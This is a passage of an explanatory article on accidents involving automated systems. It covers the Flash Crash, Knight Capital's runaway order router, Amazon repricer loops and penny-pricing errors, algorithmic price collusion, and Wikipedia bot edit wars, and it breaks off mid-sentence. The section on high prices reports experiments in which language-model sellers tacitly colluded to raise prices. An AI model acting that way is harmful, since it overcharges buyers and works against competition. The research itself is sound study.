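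They also measured how much such orders usually move the price. Across 34 days, an extra 2,400 sell orders at the levels Sarao used was associated with a price fall of at most 0.0135 basis points over the next five seconds. A basis point is a hundredth of a per cent, and the E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause. Even if the effect had repeated in full every five seconds for an hour, the total would have been less than 10 basis points. When the researchers left out 6 May, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

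This is good evidence against a large direct effect, but it comes mostly from days when the market was working normally. The same orders might have mattered more when buyers were already leaving. Terrence Hendershott, an expert for the CFTC, found that imbalances of this kind affected later prices, and Aldrich and colleagues cannot rule out that some programs watched for distant sell orders and withdrew in response. The fund company's sale and the shortage of buyers are still the better-supported explanation, since together they can account for the fall without Sarao.

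Even if Sarao contributed to the crash, nobody planned it. The government did not allege that he intended a disruption on that scale, and it accused him of similar conduct on at least eleven other days, none of which had a comparable fall. He made nearly a million dollars on 6 May, according to The London Economic, but that profit does not show that he foresaw the crash.

Sarao's involvement would, however, weaken the claim that the crash was an accident caused entirely by programs with harmless aims, because deliberate manipulation may have been one of its causes. He wanted his program to mislead other traders and push the price down. The crash would have moved the price in the direction he wanted, but much further than he intended.

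Such a contribution would also have depended on other traders' reactions, because an order that never trades can move the price only by changing what others do. If one person working from home could help set off a fall of almost $1 trillion, the market was more fragile than the staff report implied, and someone trying to cause a crash might not have needed many resources.

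## How did Knight Capital lose $460 million in 45 minutes?

Knight Capital lost the money because old code on one of its servers could not detect when a customer's order had been filled. On the morning of 1 August 2012, the code kept trading on orders that were already complete, which left Knight with the excess positions. The most detailed public account is the SEC's settlement order of 16 October 2013, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

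Engineer John Allspaw's essay *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013) warns against reading the SEC's order as a full explanation. The SEC wrote the order to compare Knight's conduct with its rules, and the document contains little about how the staff made sense of events that morning. It is therefore a better guide to what the software did than to why people acted as they did.

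### Code left over from 2003

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, much of it for brokers that serve small investors. An automated router called SMARS sent orders to the exchanges. It could split a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and send them wherever shares were available.

One of the router's functions, Power Peg, used a counter to add up the shares already traded for each parent order, and it stopped sending child orders when the total reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers, where other code could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code to use it for another purpose, which left Power Peg unable to stop by itself. Nobody tested Power Peg after the change, and the fault did no harm for seven years.

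On 1 August 2012 the NYSE was due to start its Retail Liquidity Program, a new way of trading small investors' orders. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. Its programmers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg, to identify orders for the program. Reusing it would have been safe if Knight had deleted Power Peg from every server, as it intended.

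Knight began copying the new code to its servers in stages on 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight, and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work. On seven servers, "yes" now triggered the new NYSE program, but on the eighth it still triggered Power Peg.

### One order on the eighth server

Suppose a customer wanted to buy 500 shares and Power Peg bought them 100 at a time. The sizes are invented, but the steps follow the SEC's findings.

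1. Before the market opens, the customer's broker sends the order to Knight. It reaches the eighth server with the flag set to "yes".
2. The flag activates Power Peg, which sends a child order to buy 100 shares.
3. An exchange fills that order, and Power Peg sends another. After five fills, the customer has all 500 shares.
4. Before 2005, the counter would now have stopped Power Peg. With the counter moved, Power Peg sends a sixth child order, then a seventh.
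5. Another part of Knight's system registers that the customer's order is complete, but it does not pass this information to SMARS, so Power Peg keeps buying.

The customer gets the right number of shares, and Knight owns the rest. If the customer had wanted to sell, Knight would have kept selling shares it did not have, leaving it with a short position that it would later have to close by buying shares.

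### Four million trades from 212 orders

While processing 212 customer orders, the defective code made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, for a total of over 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades and 1.9 million shares for each customer order. The code averaged roughly 1,500 trades a second, of about 100 shares each.

When the orders stopped, Knight had a long position (shares it owned) of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and a short position of about $3.15 billion in the other 74. These positions nearly offset each other, so a general rise or fall in the market would have had little effect on Knight. A 1% rise in every stock would have earned it only about $3.5 million. The loss must have come from price changes in individual stocks.

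The International Business Times reported that Nanex, a market data company, thought at the time that the program was buying at the sellers' price and almost immediately selling at the buyers' lower price, about 40 times a second in shares of the energy company Exelon. Such trading loses a little each time, but it cannot explain most of the damage. Even if Knight had bought and resold half of the 397 million shares this way, losing one cent on each, it would have lost only about $2 million.

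Knight lost more through its own effect on prices. Its buying raised share prices and its selling lowered them, and it then had to reverse those trades. Popper reported in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012) that the losses appeared to come from selling the overvalued shares back to the market.

The SEC found that in 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of trading volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, Knight's share was more than half of the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%. The most extreme example may have been Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before and rose above $14, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012).

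Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam (2015), in *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs*, found that the stocks in which Knight built large positions moved by about 4% in the direction of its trades. Prices returned to normal within a day, but for over a week large investors paid more to trade these stocks. Knight's loss was about 7% of its combined positions of $6.65 billion, so a typical 4% move explains only part of it. The rest presumably came from stocks that moved much further and from the cost of closing the positions quickly.

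The often-quoted figure of about $10 million a minute comes from dividing $460 million by 45 minutes. Knight acquired the positions in those 45 minutes, but the size of the loss was not final until it closed them. It had closed them by the next day, when it announced a loss of about $440 million (Knight Capital Group, 2012). Knight's annual report for 2012 (*Form 10-K*) puts the trading loss at $457.6 million, or $468.1 million with legal and professional costs.

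Stopping early would also have saved more than the average loss of $10 million a minute suggests. Suppose that Knight bought shares at a steady pace, that each purchase raised the price by the same amount, and that the price returned to its starting level before Knight sold. The average overpayment per share would then grow in proportion to the number of shares bought, so the total loss would grow with the square of the time. Stopping after five minutes, a ninth of the time, would have reduced the loss to 1/81, or about $6 million. At a constant $10 million a minute, the loss would have been about $50 million. The real figure is unknown, but Knight could have survived either loss.

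### Why nobody stopped it sooner

The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m., when orders for the early trading session caused an internal system at Knight to start sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of employees received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened.

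Knight had several controls that might have limited the damage, but none could stop the router.

| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks for mistaken orders | They came before SMARS, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it |
| A cap on how far child orders could move from the market price (9.5%) | It did not cover orders received before the opening, such as the 212 |
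| A $2 million limit on the account that collected the surplus positions | Knight had not linked the account to any system that could block orders |
| PMON, a program that displayed the firm's positions | It sent no alerts about the firm's exposure, did not show the limits, and ran late when trading was heavy |

The most important missed opportunity was the $2 million limit in the third row. The surplus positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount, and at the average pace they would have passed the limit within a second. An automatic block at the limit would have prevented almost the whole loss. Knight already had automatic blocks on some of one trading group's strategies, which shut down when they exceeded their loss limits.

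Knight's senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but the account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. NYSE officials also spotted the unusual trading and warned Knight that it was the source, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Knight had no procedure for such an incident, and its technology team tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market and generating an average of 90,000 trades a minute.

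One attempted repair made matters worse. The team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, presumably because the newest change looked like the cause. But incoming orders still had the flag set to "yes", and without the new code that flag activated Power Peg, so all eight servers could now send endless child orders. The SEC did not say when this happened, so the loss can't be divided between the original mistake and the repair.

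Knight's technicians responded to the bad software update in the standard way, by returning to an earlier version. That version contained the fault, so they spread Power Peg to the other servers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists automated rollback among the controls that Knight's case calls for, but automatically rolling back the router's code alone would have spread Power Peg faster than the technicians did. The team needed either to stop setting the flag or to disconnect the router. Disconnecting the router would have worked even if they did not know the cause.

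*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for handling incidents with advanced AI models, cites Knight as evidence that automated systems can fail too quickly for people to keep up without automatic defences. The individual trades were too fast for people to follow, but 45 minutes was long enough to see that something was wrong. Knight's staff ran out of time because they tried to understand the fault before cutting the connection. The SEC concluded that the firm's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

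### An earlier mistake

Knight had made a similar but smaller error ten months earlier. In October 2011 it used test data in a weekend disaster drill. On Monday morning one of its market-making desks mistakenly kept using the data to set the prices at which it offered to trade, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight changed the system to run only during market hours and to stop offering prices after a trade. It also added the test data to a checklist. These were reasonable repairs to that system, but Knight did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. In 2011, its compliance department assessed the firm's controls mostly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself failed.

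The earlier loss might suggest that a disaster was bound to happen, and *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) estimates a 98% chance of failure each time Knight installed software. Its formula for expected loss multiplies the chance of a failure, the chance that a failure causes harm (0.9), and the largest possible loss ($500 million). Setting the expected loss equal to the $440 million that Knight first reported gives a failure chance of 440/(0.9 × 500), or 0.98.

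But $440 million was the loss on a single day, not the average over all of Knight's software updates. The same calculation would give 98% even if Knight had installed a thousand updates safely before this one. The accident shows that Knight's checks could miss a serious error, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often they would.

### Rescue, merger and penalty

Knight's share price fell from about $10 to $2.58 in two days, dropping 32% on the day of the accident and 63% on the next. Some trading partners stopped sending it orders. NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks but cancelled trades from the morning of the accident in only six, including Wizzard Software, The TRADE reported. Over the weekend, Knight asked the SEC to let it cancel more of the mistaken trades, according to Lincoln Daily News (2012), but the agency refused.

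On 6 August a group of financial firms rescued Knight with $400 million in exchange for a large stake, at an effective price of $1.50 a share. One of them was Getco, a rival trading firm. In December Getco agreed to buy Knight and offered Knight's shareholders $3.75 a share in cash or a share in the combined company, according to AP (2012). The two firms completed the merger on 1 July 2013, according to KCG Holdings' *Knight Capital Group And GETCO Complete Merger* (2013).

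Knight also paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its trading loss, and agreed to have an independent consultant review its controls. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to the market.

### A runaway program

The first explanations of the accident differed on whether other firms' programs had caused the loss. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) suggested that Knight's system should have been trading harmlessly with itself, but that other traders' computers detected the activity and "jumped in too", turning a harmless fault into a disaster. A former bank technologist quoted in WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* thought instead that Knight's program had failed to register completed trades and so kept trading.

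The SEC's findings support the second explanation. SMARS was sending real orders to outside markets, so Knight would have accumulated unwanted shares even if no other trader had changed its behaviour. Power Peg kept repeating its orders because the counter was missing. It needed someone to trade with, but it did not need other programs to react by trading more. In the Flash Crash, by contrast, the fund company's program adjusted its sales to the volume of trading, which other programs were increasing.

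Other traders affected the size of Knight's loss. Bogousslavsky and colleagues found that the affected stocks became much less liquid during the accident, which would have made Knight's purchases and sales more expensive. Some programs may also have bought alongside Knight and pushed prices higher. These reactions could have increased the loss considerably, though the published evidence does not show by how much. But they did not keep Power Peg running, and Knight could stop the orders without any other firm's cooperation.

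The case for calling Knight an interaction accident within a single firm is stronger. Drawing on 189 interviews, Min and Borch (2022) argue in *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* that automated markets are prone to large accidents because they combine complex interactions with tight coupling, where one part's failure reaches the next with little delay or slack for intervention. Knight's systems had both features. The moved counter, the reused flag and the missed server were each harmless alone, but together they sent millions of orders to the market before anyone could agree on a repair.

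The Knight Capital accident came from an interaction between changes to one firm's software, not from a chain of programs reacting to one another, so it belongs with cases of runaway programs. It is good evidence that a simple program with no harmful goal can nearly destroy its owner, but weak evidence that many sound programs acting together are dangerous, because Power Peg was defective. The SEC concluded that testing Power Peg in 2005, seven years before the accident, could have revealed the missing counter.

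## How did two pricing programs raise a book to $23.7 million on Amazon?

Together, the two Amazon booksellers' programs raised both sellers' prices for the book by about 27% a day. Unlike Knight's defective router, these programs followed their owners' rules exactly. The rules caused trouble only in combination, which makes the case a clear example of an interaction cascade.

In April 2011 a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones for more than a million dollars each. Eisen's blog post *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database later reprinted, describes how he followed the prices of the two new copies every day until they collapsed.

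### The two rules

The sellers traded under the names profnath and bordeebook. Once a day, profnath's price changed to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, just below it. Some hours later, bordeebook's price changed to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Eisen worked out both multipliers from the listings but could only guess at the sellers' reasons.

Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted it to be the cheapest new one by a tiny margin. Bordeebook's rule is odder, since a seller who always charges 27% more than a visible rival should expect few sales. Bordeebook had far more positive customer ratings, and some buyers might have paid extra for a seller they trusted. But Eisen thought it more likely that bordeebook did not own the book. If a customer ordered it, bordeebook would buy a copy elsewhere and send it on, so its price had to cover that purchase and leave a profit. If profnath charged $100,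 for example, bordeebook would charge $127.06.

If Eisen guessed correctly, each rule was reasonable as long as the other seller's price reflected what the book was worth. Neither rule seems to have used any other information, such as the price of the used copies or whether anyone was buying, so no outside signal could bring the prices back down.

### The arithmetic

Each round multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.2684. The more expensive copy cost $2,198,177.95 when Eisen's laboratory first saw it, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

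| Rounds | Calculated price of the dearer copy | Price on Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (starting point) | $2,198,177.95 |
| 1 | $2,788,233 | nearly $2.8 million |
| 2 | $3,536,675 | $3,536,675.57 |
| 10 | $23,698,697 | $23,698,655.93 |

After ten rounds the calculation is about $41 too high, which is within the error expected from rounding the multipliers, so the two rules explain the whole rise.

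The dates also fit ten rounds in ten days. Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, according to a CNN report quoted in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011). Two rises had happened by the end of the second day, leaving eight for the next nine days, so some rounds must have taken a little longer than 24 hours.

The loop had probably been running for weeks before anyone noticed. At one round a day, the price doubled about every three days. If bordeebook's copy had started at $134.97, the price it returned to afterwards, it would have needed about 41 rounds to pass $2 million. At that pace, either seller could have checked the listing and stopped the loop.

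More generally, if one program multiplies its rival's price by *a* and the other by *b*, the loop gain is *ab*. The price grows exponentially if *ab* is above 1, falls towards zero if below 1, and stays where it started if exactly 1. If both sellers had used profnath's multiplier, the gain would have been 0.9966, and the price would have halved in about 204 rounds. That would take nearly seven months at one round a day, but only 17 hours at one round every five minutes. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024), a survey of 185 repricing tools, or "repricers", found that many modern ones are advertised as reacting within a few minutes.

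Some repricers add or subtract a fixed sum instead. If two sellers each set their price $1 below the other's, the price falls by $2 a round, from $30 to zero in 15 rounds.

A price limit in either program would have stopped the loop. If profnath had set a maximum of $200, bordeebook's price would have stopped at $254.12. A minimum price stops a fall in the same way. Hern (2012), in *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, says that sellers who used the tools well would presumably have set an upper bound at which the software would alert a person. Calzolari and Hanspach list maximum and minimum prices among the standard settings of rule-based repricers.

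On 19 April, the day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. Bordeebook's new price was still 1.27059 times profnath's, so its rule had not changed, and one seller's correction had brought down both prices. By 23 April the price was back up to $237.19, according to Anderson's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*. It was climbing more slowly than before, since four more rounds of the old loop would have taken bordeebook's copy to about $349.

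### Goods for a penny

Sellers lost much more when a pricing tool made the opposite error and set prices too low. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on 12 December 2014, RepricerExpress, a repricing tool made by a company in Derry, Northern Ireland, sent wrong prices to Amazon's UK site. The Guardian's *Amazon sellers hit by nightmare before Christmas as glitch cuts prices* reports that thousands of items fell to as little as 1p. Shoppers bought 10, 50 or 100 of the same item.

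| Seller | What shoppers bought | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| MB Housewares (toys and games) | 1,600 orders in an hour | Over £30,000 of orders already marked as dispatched |
| Kiddymania (fancy dress) | 675 items | £15,000–20,000, by the owner's estimate |
| TV Village (televisions and phones) | 59 phones at 1p each, in one order | Stock worth £1,500 |
| Go2Games (video games) | 220 orders that Amazon shipped automatically | Goods worth £10,990.78, sold for £146.59 |

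The Go2Games figures, from Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014), are the most exact, because the others come from owners who were still counting their stock. Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* adds that Go2Games would have lost well over £350,000 if every order had gone through, so cancellations prevented about 97% of the potential loss. Amazon said it had cancelled the vast majority of the affected orders. It refused to reimburse sellers for the rest and told them to contact the software company, which had not offered compensation either, according to Derry Daily's *Derry company in more trouble over 1p Amazon pricing error* (2014).

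The cause remains uncertain. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) says that the tool generated a "self-reinforcing loop", which would mean that prices fell through the same kind of feedback that had raised the price of the fly book. In a statement that ChannelX (2014) printed in full, RepricerExpress's chief executive said only that a problem had caused the tool to send incorrect prices and that the company was still investigating. Mattresses, headphones and batteries all dropped to a penny within the same hour, which fits a single fault in shared software better than many separate price wars. The accident may therefore have more in common with Knight Capital's runaway program than with the two booksellers' pricing programs.

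The penny prices did more harm than the $23.7 million price because people accepted them. An absurdly high price might lose the seller a sale, but somebody will buy a phone for a penny as soon as they see it. Shoppers spread links to the bargains while Go2Games' staff were at their Christmas party. Sellers who packed their own orders could still cancel them, but those who paid Amazon to ship for them lost goods overnight, because its warehouse system sent out orders automatically and nobody there checked whether the prices made sense. RepricerExpress was sending correct prices again about an hour after the first report, but restoring the old ones took several more hours.

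Buyers' common sense protects sellers from a pricing error only when the price is too high and a person decides whether to buy. No person made that decision for the Flash Crash trades at $100,000 a share.

### High prices that stay put

Interacting programs can also settle, without a runaway loop, on prices that are too high but not absurd. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. A program that matches its rival's price has a multiplier of 1, so two such programs keep the price wherever it starts, and neither seller gains much by cutting it.

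Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, tested this with 966 people, who built pricing rules on a screen modelled on commercial repricing software. In each of 50 periods, two sellers competed to sell one item at a price between 2 and 10, and the lower price won. If both charge 10, each earns 5 per period on average. A seller who cuts to 9 earns 9 once, a gain of 4. But if the rival's program then matches the cut, each earns only 4.5 per period from then on, which cancels the gain after eight periods.

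Without guidance, participants built rules that produced an average price of about 3.4, compared with 2 under full competition. A short warning about price wars, like those that repricing companies publish, raised the average to about 4.1. When the screen also offered a one-click rule that started at 10 and then matched the rival's price, the average rose to about 5.3. Most of the differences came from higher starting prices, as expected if matching rules hold a price in place. Pairs of language models that reasoned at length before choosing their rules reached 5.2 without any warning or suggested rule.

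In earlier experiments, Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021) showed that programs that learned by trial and error could learn to charge high prices. Calvano's programs also learned to punish a rival that cut its price. Critics replied that some of these results might have arisen because the programs had not tried enough alternatives. The programs also learned far too slowly to matter in practice. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, puts the learning time in Calvano's experiment at about a million price changes, or 114 years at one change an hour. Frick's more modern programs needed about 50,000, or just under six years. In 36% of the simulations, they had learned to respond to a price cut in a way that made the cut unprofitable.

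Language models have largely removed this objection, because they can reach high prices within a few dozen periods. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, put four of them in charge of four competing firms. The models could not communicate and were told only to maximise long-run profit. When all four firms used the same model, those using Anthropic's Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available to a monopoly, compared with 72% for Google's Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. Firms using OpenAI's GPT captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and never settled, a milder version of the fly book's climb. These were each company's cheapest models with reasoning turned down, so the ranking may not hold for stronger ones.

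The high prices fall in some conditions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two sellers run by similar language models charged 22% more than the competitive price. The gap fell to 10% when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less market data. With five sellers it was 3%. Lee found that mixing models from different companies did not by itself reduce collusion, but those sellers all had the same goal and the same data. Differences in sellers' goals and data may therefore protect buyers more than differences in which company's model they use.

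People can also disrupt the pattern. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports only limited evidence of collusion when participants could choose whether to use a pricing program and override its decisions, partly because they kept undercutting the program's prices. But high prices can arise without cooperation from both sides. In *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, Brown and MacKay (2025) show in a mathematical model that a single firm with a fast program can push prices up even if its rival thinks only of the present, because the program commits to a rule that makes a high price the rival's most profitable choice. Even a program that never reacts to its rival can lead a learning program to raise its prices, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025).

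Evidence from real markets is more mixed. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German petrol stations, and had to infer which ones used pricing software from changes in how they set prices. According to Frick's summary, profit margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted the software, but did not change significantly when only one did. The increase took a couple of years.

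Repricers at first lowered online prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, the economist Leon Musolff found that sellers who adopted a repricer cut their prices by 17% on average, and market prices fell by almost 10%. Repricing companies responded with "resetting" rules, which raise the price at regular intervals in the hope that rivals will follow. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, resetting eventually raised prices by 11.4%, though such rules were still rare. Zhao and Berman, in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), argue from simulations and Amazon data that prices may even end up lower when programs also set sellers' advertising bids.

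Such prices may be legal, because US antitrust law generally requires an agreement. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that Las Vegas casino hotels had inflated room prices by using the same software. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* explains that each hotel's independent decision to use it was not enough to show an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission's case against Amazon, filed in 2023, concerns a single company's program. The agency alleges that Amazon identified products whose prices rivals tended to match, raised its own prices for them, and kept the increases once the rivals had followed. Amazon denies this, and the case was still open in October 2026, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

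## Did Wikipedia's editing bots fight each other?

Wikipedia's bots rarely fought, although they undid one another's edits hundreds of thousands of times. Most of the time, a person had renamed a page or changed a rule, and a bot was updating the encyclopedia to match. A few pairs of bots did get stuck in loops, repeatedly undoing each other's edits, and at least two of these loops were interaction cascades.

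### What the bots do and who approves them

Volunteers write bots to correct spelling, undo vandalism, flag possible copyright violations and add links between Wikipedia's language editions. Bots usually make up less than 0.1% of an edition's editors, but in 2014 they made about 15% of all edits across Wikipedia, according to *Even Good Bots Fight*. In some small editions they make more than half of the edits.

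R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker describe how Wikipedia approves bots in their replication, *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. On the English Wikipedia, no bot may edit articles without permission from the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of programmers and other editors that has existed in some form since 2004. The group approves each bot for a well-defined task. Owners must program their bots to leave a short summary of each edit, and they must answer complaints about the bots. The group can withdraw its approval, and any of the edition's roughly 1,250 administrators can temporarily block a bot that malfunctions. Dozens of other editions have similar rules, and a stricter global process covers smaller editions without their own.

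### How software detects a revert

Wikipedia keeps every version of every page. To find reverts, researchers calculate a hash of each version, a short code that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different for texts that differ. If version 8 of a page has the same hash as version 5, whoever saved version 8 restored the old text and removed the changes made in versions 6 and 7. *Even Good Bots Fight* counts this as a revert of the editor who saved version 6, the first to change the text of version 5.

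This method works in any language without anyone having to read the pages. It misses partial reverts, which remove only some of an earlier edit, and it cannot show why an editor restored the old text. Earlier research had found that frequent reverts were a good predictor of conflict between human editors. But a person who reverts an edit has usually seen it and objected to it, while a bot can restore old text without comparing the two versions.

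### The first count

*Even Good Bots Fight*, by Milena Tsvetkova, Ruth García-Gavilanes, Luciano Floridi and Taha Yasseri of the University of Oxford, appeared in a journal in February 2017. It covers 13 language editions from January 2001 until 2010 or 2011, depending on the edition. The team identified 1,549 bots, treated bots with the same owner as one, and left out cases in which a bot reverted itself. The study's supplement gives these figures for four of the editions:

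| Edition | Reverts of other bots, per bot | Reverts of other people, per person | Bot–bot reverts per 1,000 bot edits | Human–human reverts per 1,000 human edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 105 | 3.1 | 2 | 79 |
| German | 24 | 2.2 | 4 | 69 |
| Portuguese | 185 | 2.3 | 6 | 66 |
| Arabic | 162 | 2.2 | 11 | 44 |

Over the whole period, the average bot on the English Wikipedia reverted other bots 105 times, while the average person reverted other people about 3 times. But bots also edit far more than people do. Per edit, English bots reverted each other about a fortieth as often as people did. The gap between language editions also shrinks when measured per edit. Portuguese bots reverted each other nearly eight times as often as German ones per bot, but about one and a half times as often per edit.

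The study warned that the higher totals did not mean bots fought more than humans, but the publicity omitted this caution. The University of Oxford's press release, *Computer bots are like humans, having fights lasting years*, put the English bots' reverts at three times the human rate, which matches neither measure. Popular Science's *Wikipedia bots spent years fighting silent, tiny battles with each other* is typical of the headlines that followed.

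Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions, such as the link from the English article on Japan to the French one. The articles that bots reverted each other on most, including Uzbekistan, Niels Bohr and Arnold Schwarzenegger, tended to be the same in every edition. People in different editions fought over different articles. The Oxford team suspected that the bots conflicted because naming rules differed slightly between editions and bot owners had no formal way to coordinate.

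The exchanges were slow, with a typical gap of about a month between one revert and the next for a pair of bots. For pairs of people, the gaps clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. The press release misreported the one-month gap as the average delay between an edit and its first revert. Geiger and Halfaker later measured that delay for seven editions and found a median of 62 days overall and 138 days on the English Wikipedia.

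The Oxford team attributed the slowness to bots working through articles systematically and usually having to wait ten seconds between edits. At that rate, a bot with 250,000 pages on its list would need about 29 days to return to the same page.

Some exchanges lasted for years, but the study counted all the reverts between two bots as one exchange, even if they occurred in different articles. Suppose bot A undoes bot B's edit to the article on Estonia in March, and bot B undoes bot A's edit to the article on Niels Bohr in June. The study would record a three-month exchange of reverts, even though neither bot had responded to the other.

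The two studies appear to contradict each other because they measured reverts differently. The Oxford team looked at pairs of editors and found reverts in both directions in 46% of bot pairs on English Wikipedia, compared with 9% of human pairs. Geiger and Halfaker looked at each page separately and found that in 93.9% of cases the reverted bot never reverted the other bot on that page.

### One rename, edit by edit

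Geiger and Halfaker had each been active on Wikipedia for more than ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts the site. They therefore knew how to interpret the edits, but they also had some stake in Wikipedia's reputation. They published their data and code so that others could check the results.

They collected 561,936 reverts between bots in articles across seven Wikipedia editions up to the end of 2016, and read individual cases in context. One case involved Xqbot and DarknessBot, which the Oxford team had mentioned to journalists as an example of conflict.

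Both bots repair double redirects. When someone renames an article, the old title becomes a redirect, a page that sends readers to the new title. If someone renames the article again, the oldest title leads to a redirect instead of the article. A bot can fix this by pointing the oldest title directly to the newest one.

The title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States originally had a hyphen between the countries' names. The table tracks the page that remained at that title.

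| Date | What happened | Where the hyphenated page led |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July 2008 | An editor replaced the hyphen in the article's title with a dash | To the title with a dash |
| 15 February 2009 | Another editor put spaces around the dash | To the title with a dash, now itself a redirect |
| Less than five hours later | Xqbot repaired the double redirect | To the title with a spaced dash |
| 15 September 2009 | A third editor removed the spaces | To the title with a spaced dash, now itself a redirect |
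| The same day | DarknessBot repaired the double redirect | To the title with a dash |

DarknessBot's repair left the page exactly as it had been before Xqbot's edit, so the hashes matched and the software recorded a revert. Other old titles needed the same repair, and within minutes the one rename had produced 25 reverts between bots. But the two bots were running the same code for the same purpose. The editors had either disagreed about a dash or followed a style guide that changed.

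DarknessBot was reacting to the rename, so this was not an interaction cascade. The bot would have made the same edit if a person, rather than Xqbot, had updated the page in February.

### Routine work that looks like conflict

Each language edition of Wikipedia used to store its own list of links to the matching articles in other languages. When someone renamed an English article, bots updated the lists in the other editions. If someone later changed the name back, the bots restored the old lists everywhere. This could explain why the same articles had the most reverts in so many editions.

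In 2013 Wikidata, a shared database, took over these links, and a bot called Addbot removed the old lists. Its owner had applied for permission in February, received it from the approvals group within two days, and obtained consent from other editions. Between 5 and 25 March Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on the English Wikipedia, so a count of reverts alone would rank this approved cleanup as the most aggressive bot conflict on record.

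Some bots undo each other's work by design. When an administrator locks a page for a week, one bot adds a notice and another removes it once the lock expires. On the page where editors of the English Wikipedia report vandals, some bots add reports and others remove them after an administrator has dealt with them. That page accounts for 54,946 reverts between bots, but the main figures of both studies don't include them because the page is not an article.

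Geiger and Halfaker could not read half a million edits, so they classified the edits by their summaries. They identified more than 60 patterns of wording that bots used for particular tasks, and checked random samples against the changes made to the pages.

| Type of revert between bots in articles | English | German | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links between languages | 49.4% | 95.5% | 91.8% |
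| Double redirects | 45.2% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Notices, categories and other routine work | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Other edits with "revert" in the summary | 0.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Known conflicts | 1.4% | under 0.1% | none found |
| Unclassified | 1.1% | 2.6% | 4.9% |

Across all seven editions, the last three rows made up 3.5% of the total, so Geiger and Halfaker estimated that at most 4% of the reverts were genuine conflicts. For a narrower estimate, they counted only the reverts in those rows that came within 180 days, on pages with more than one revert between the same two bots. That left 3,007 reverts, or about 0.5%.

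The narrower estimate may be too low. If two bot owners disagreed and one's bot undid the other bot's work once on each of a thousand pages, the estimate would include none of those reverts. Even the 4% figure depends on edit summaries, which describe what a programmer meant the bot to do, so a faulty bot's edits can be classified as routine.

Neither percentage applies directly to the years the Oxford team studied. Reverts between bots peaked in 2013, when bots were clearing out the old language links, which added many routine reverts to the total. The share of real conflicts before 2011 could have been higher, but it was probably still small because link maintenance already accounted for most of the reverts in those years.

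### The real conflicts

The most intense conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found took place in July 2016. AnomieBOT repaired broken references in articles. Cyberbot II looked for references with dead links and was supposed to add a link to a saved copy in the Internet Archive, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. The two bots then went round in a loop:

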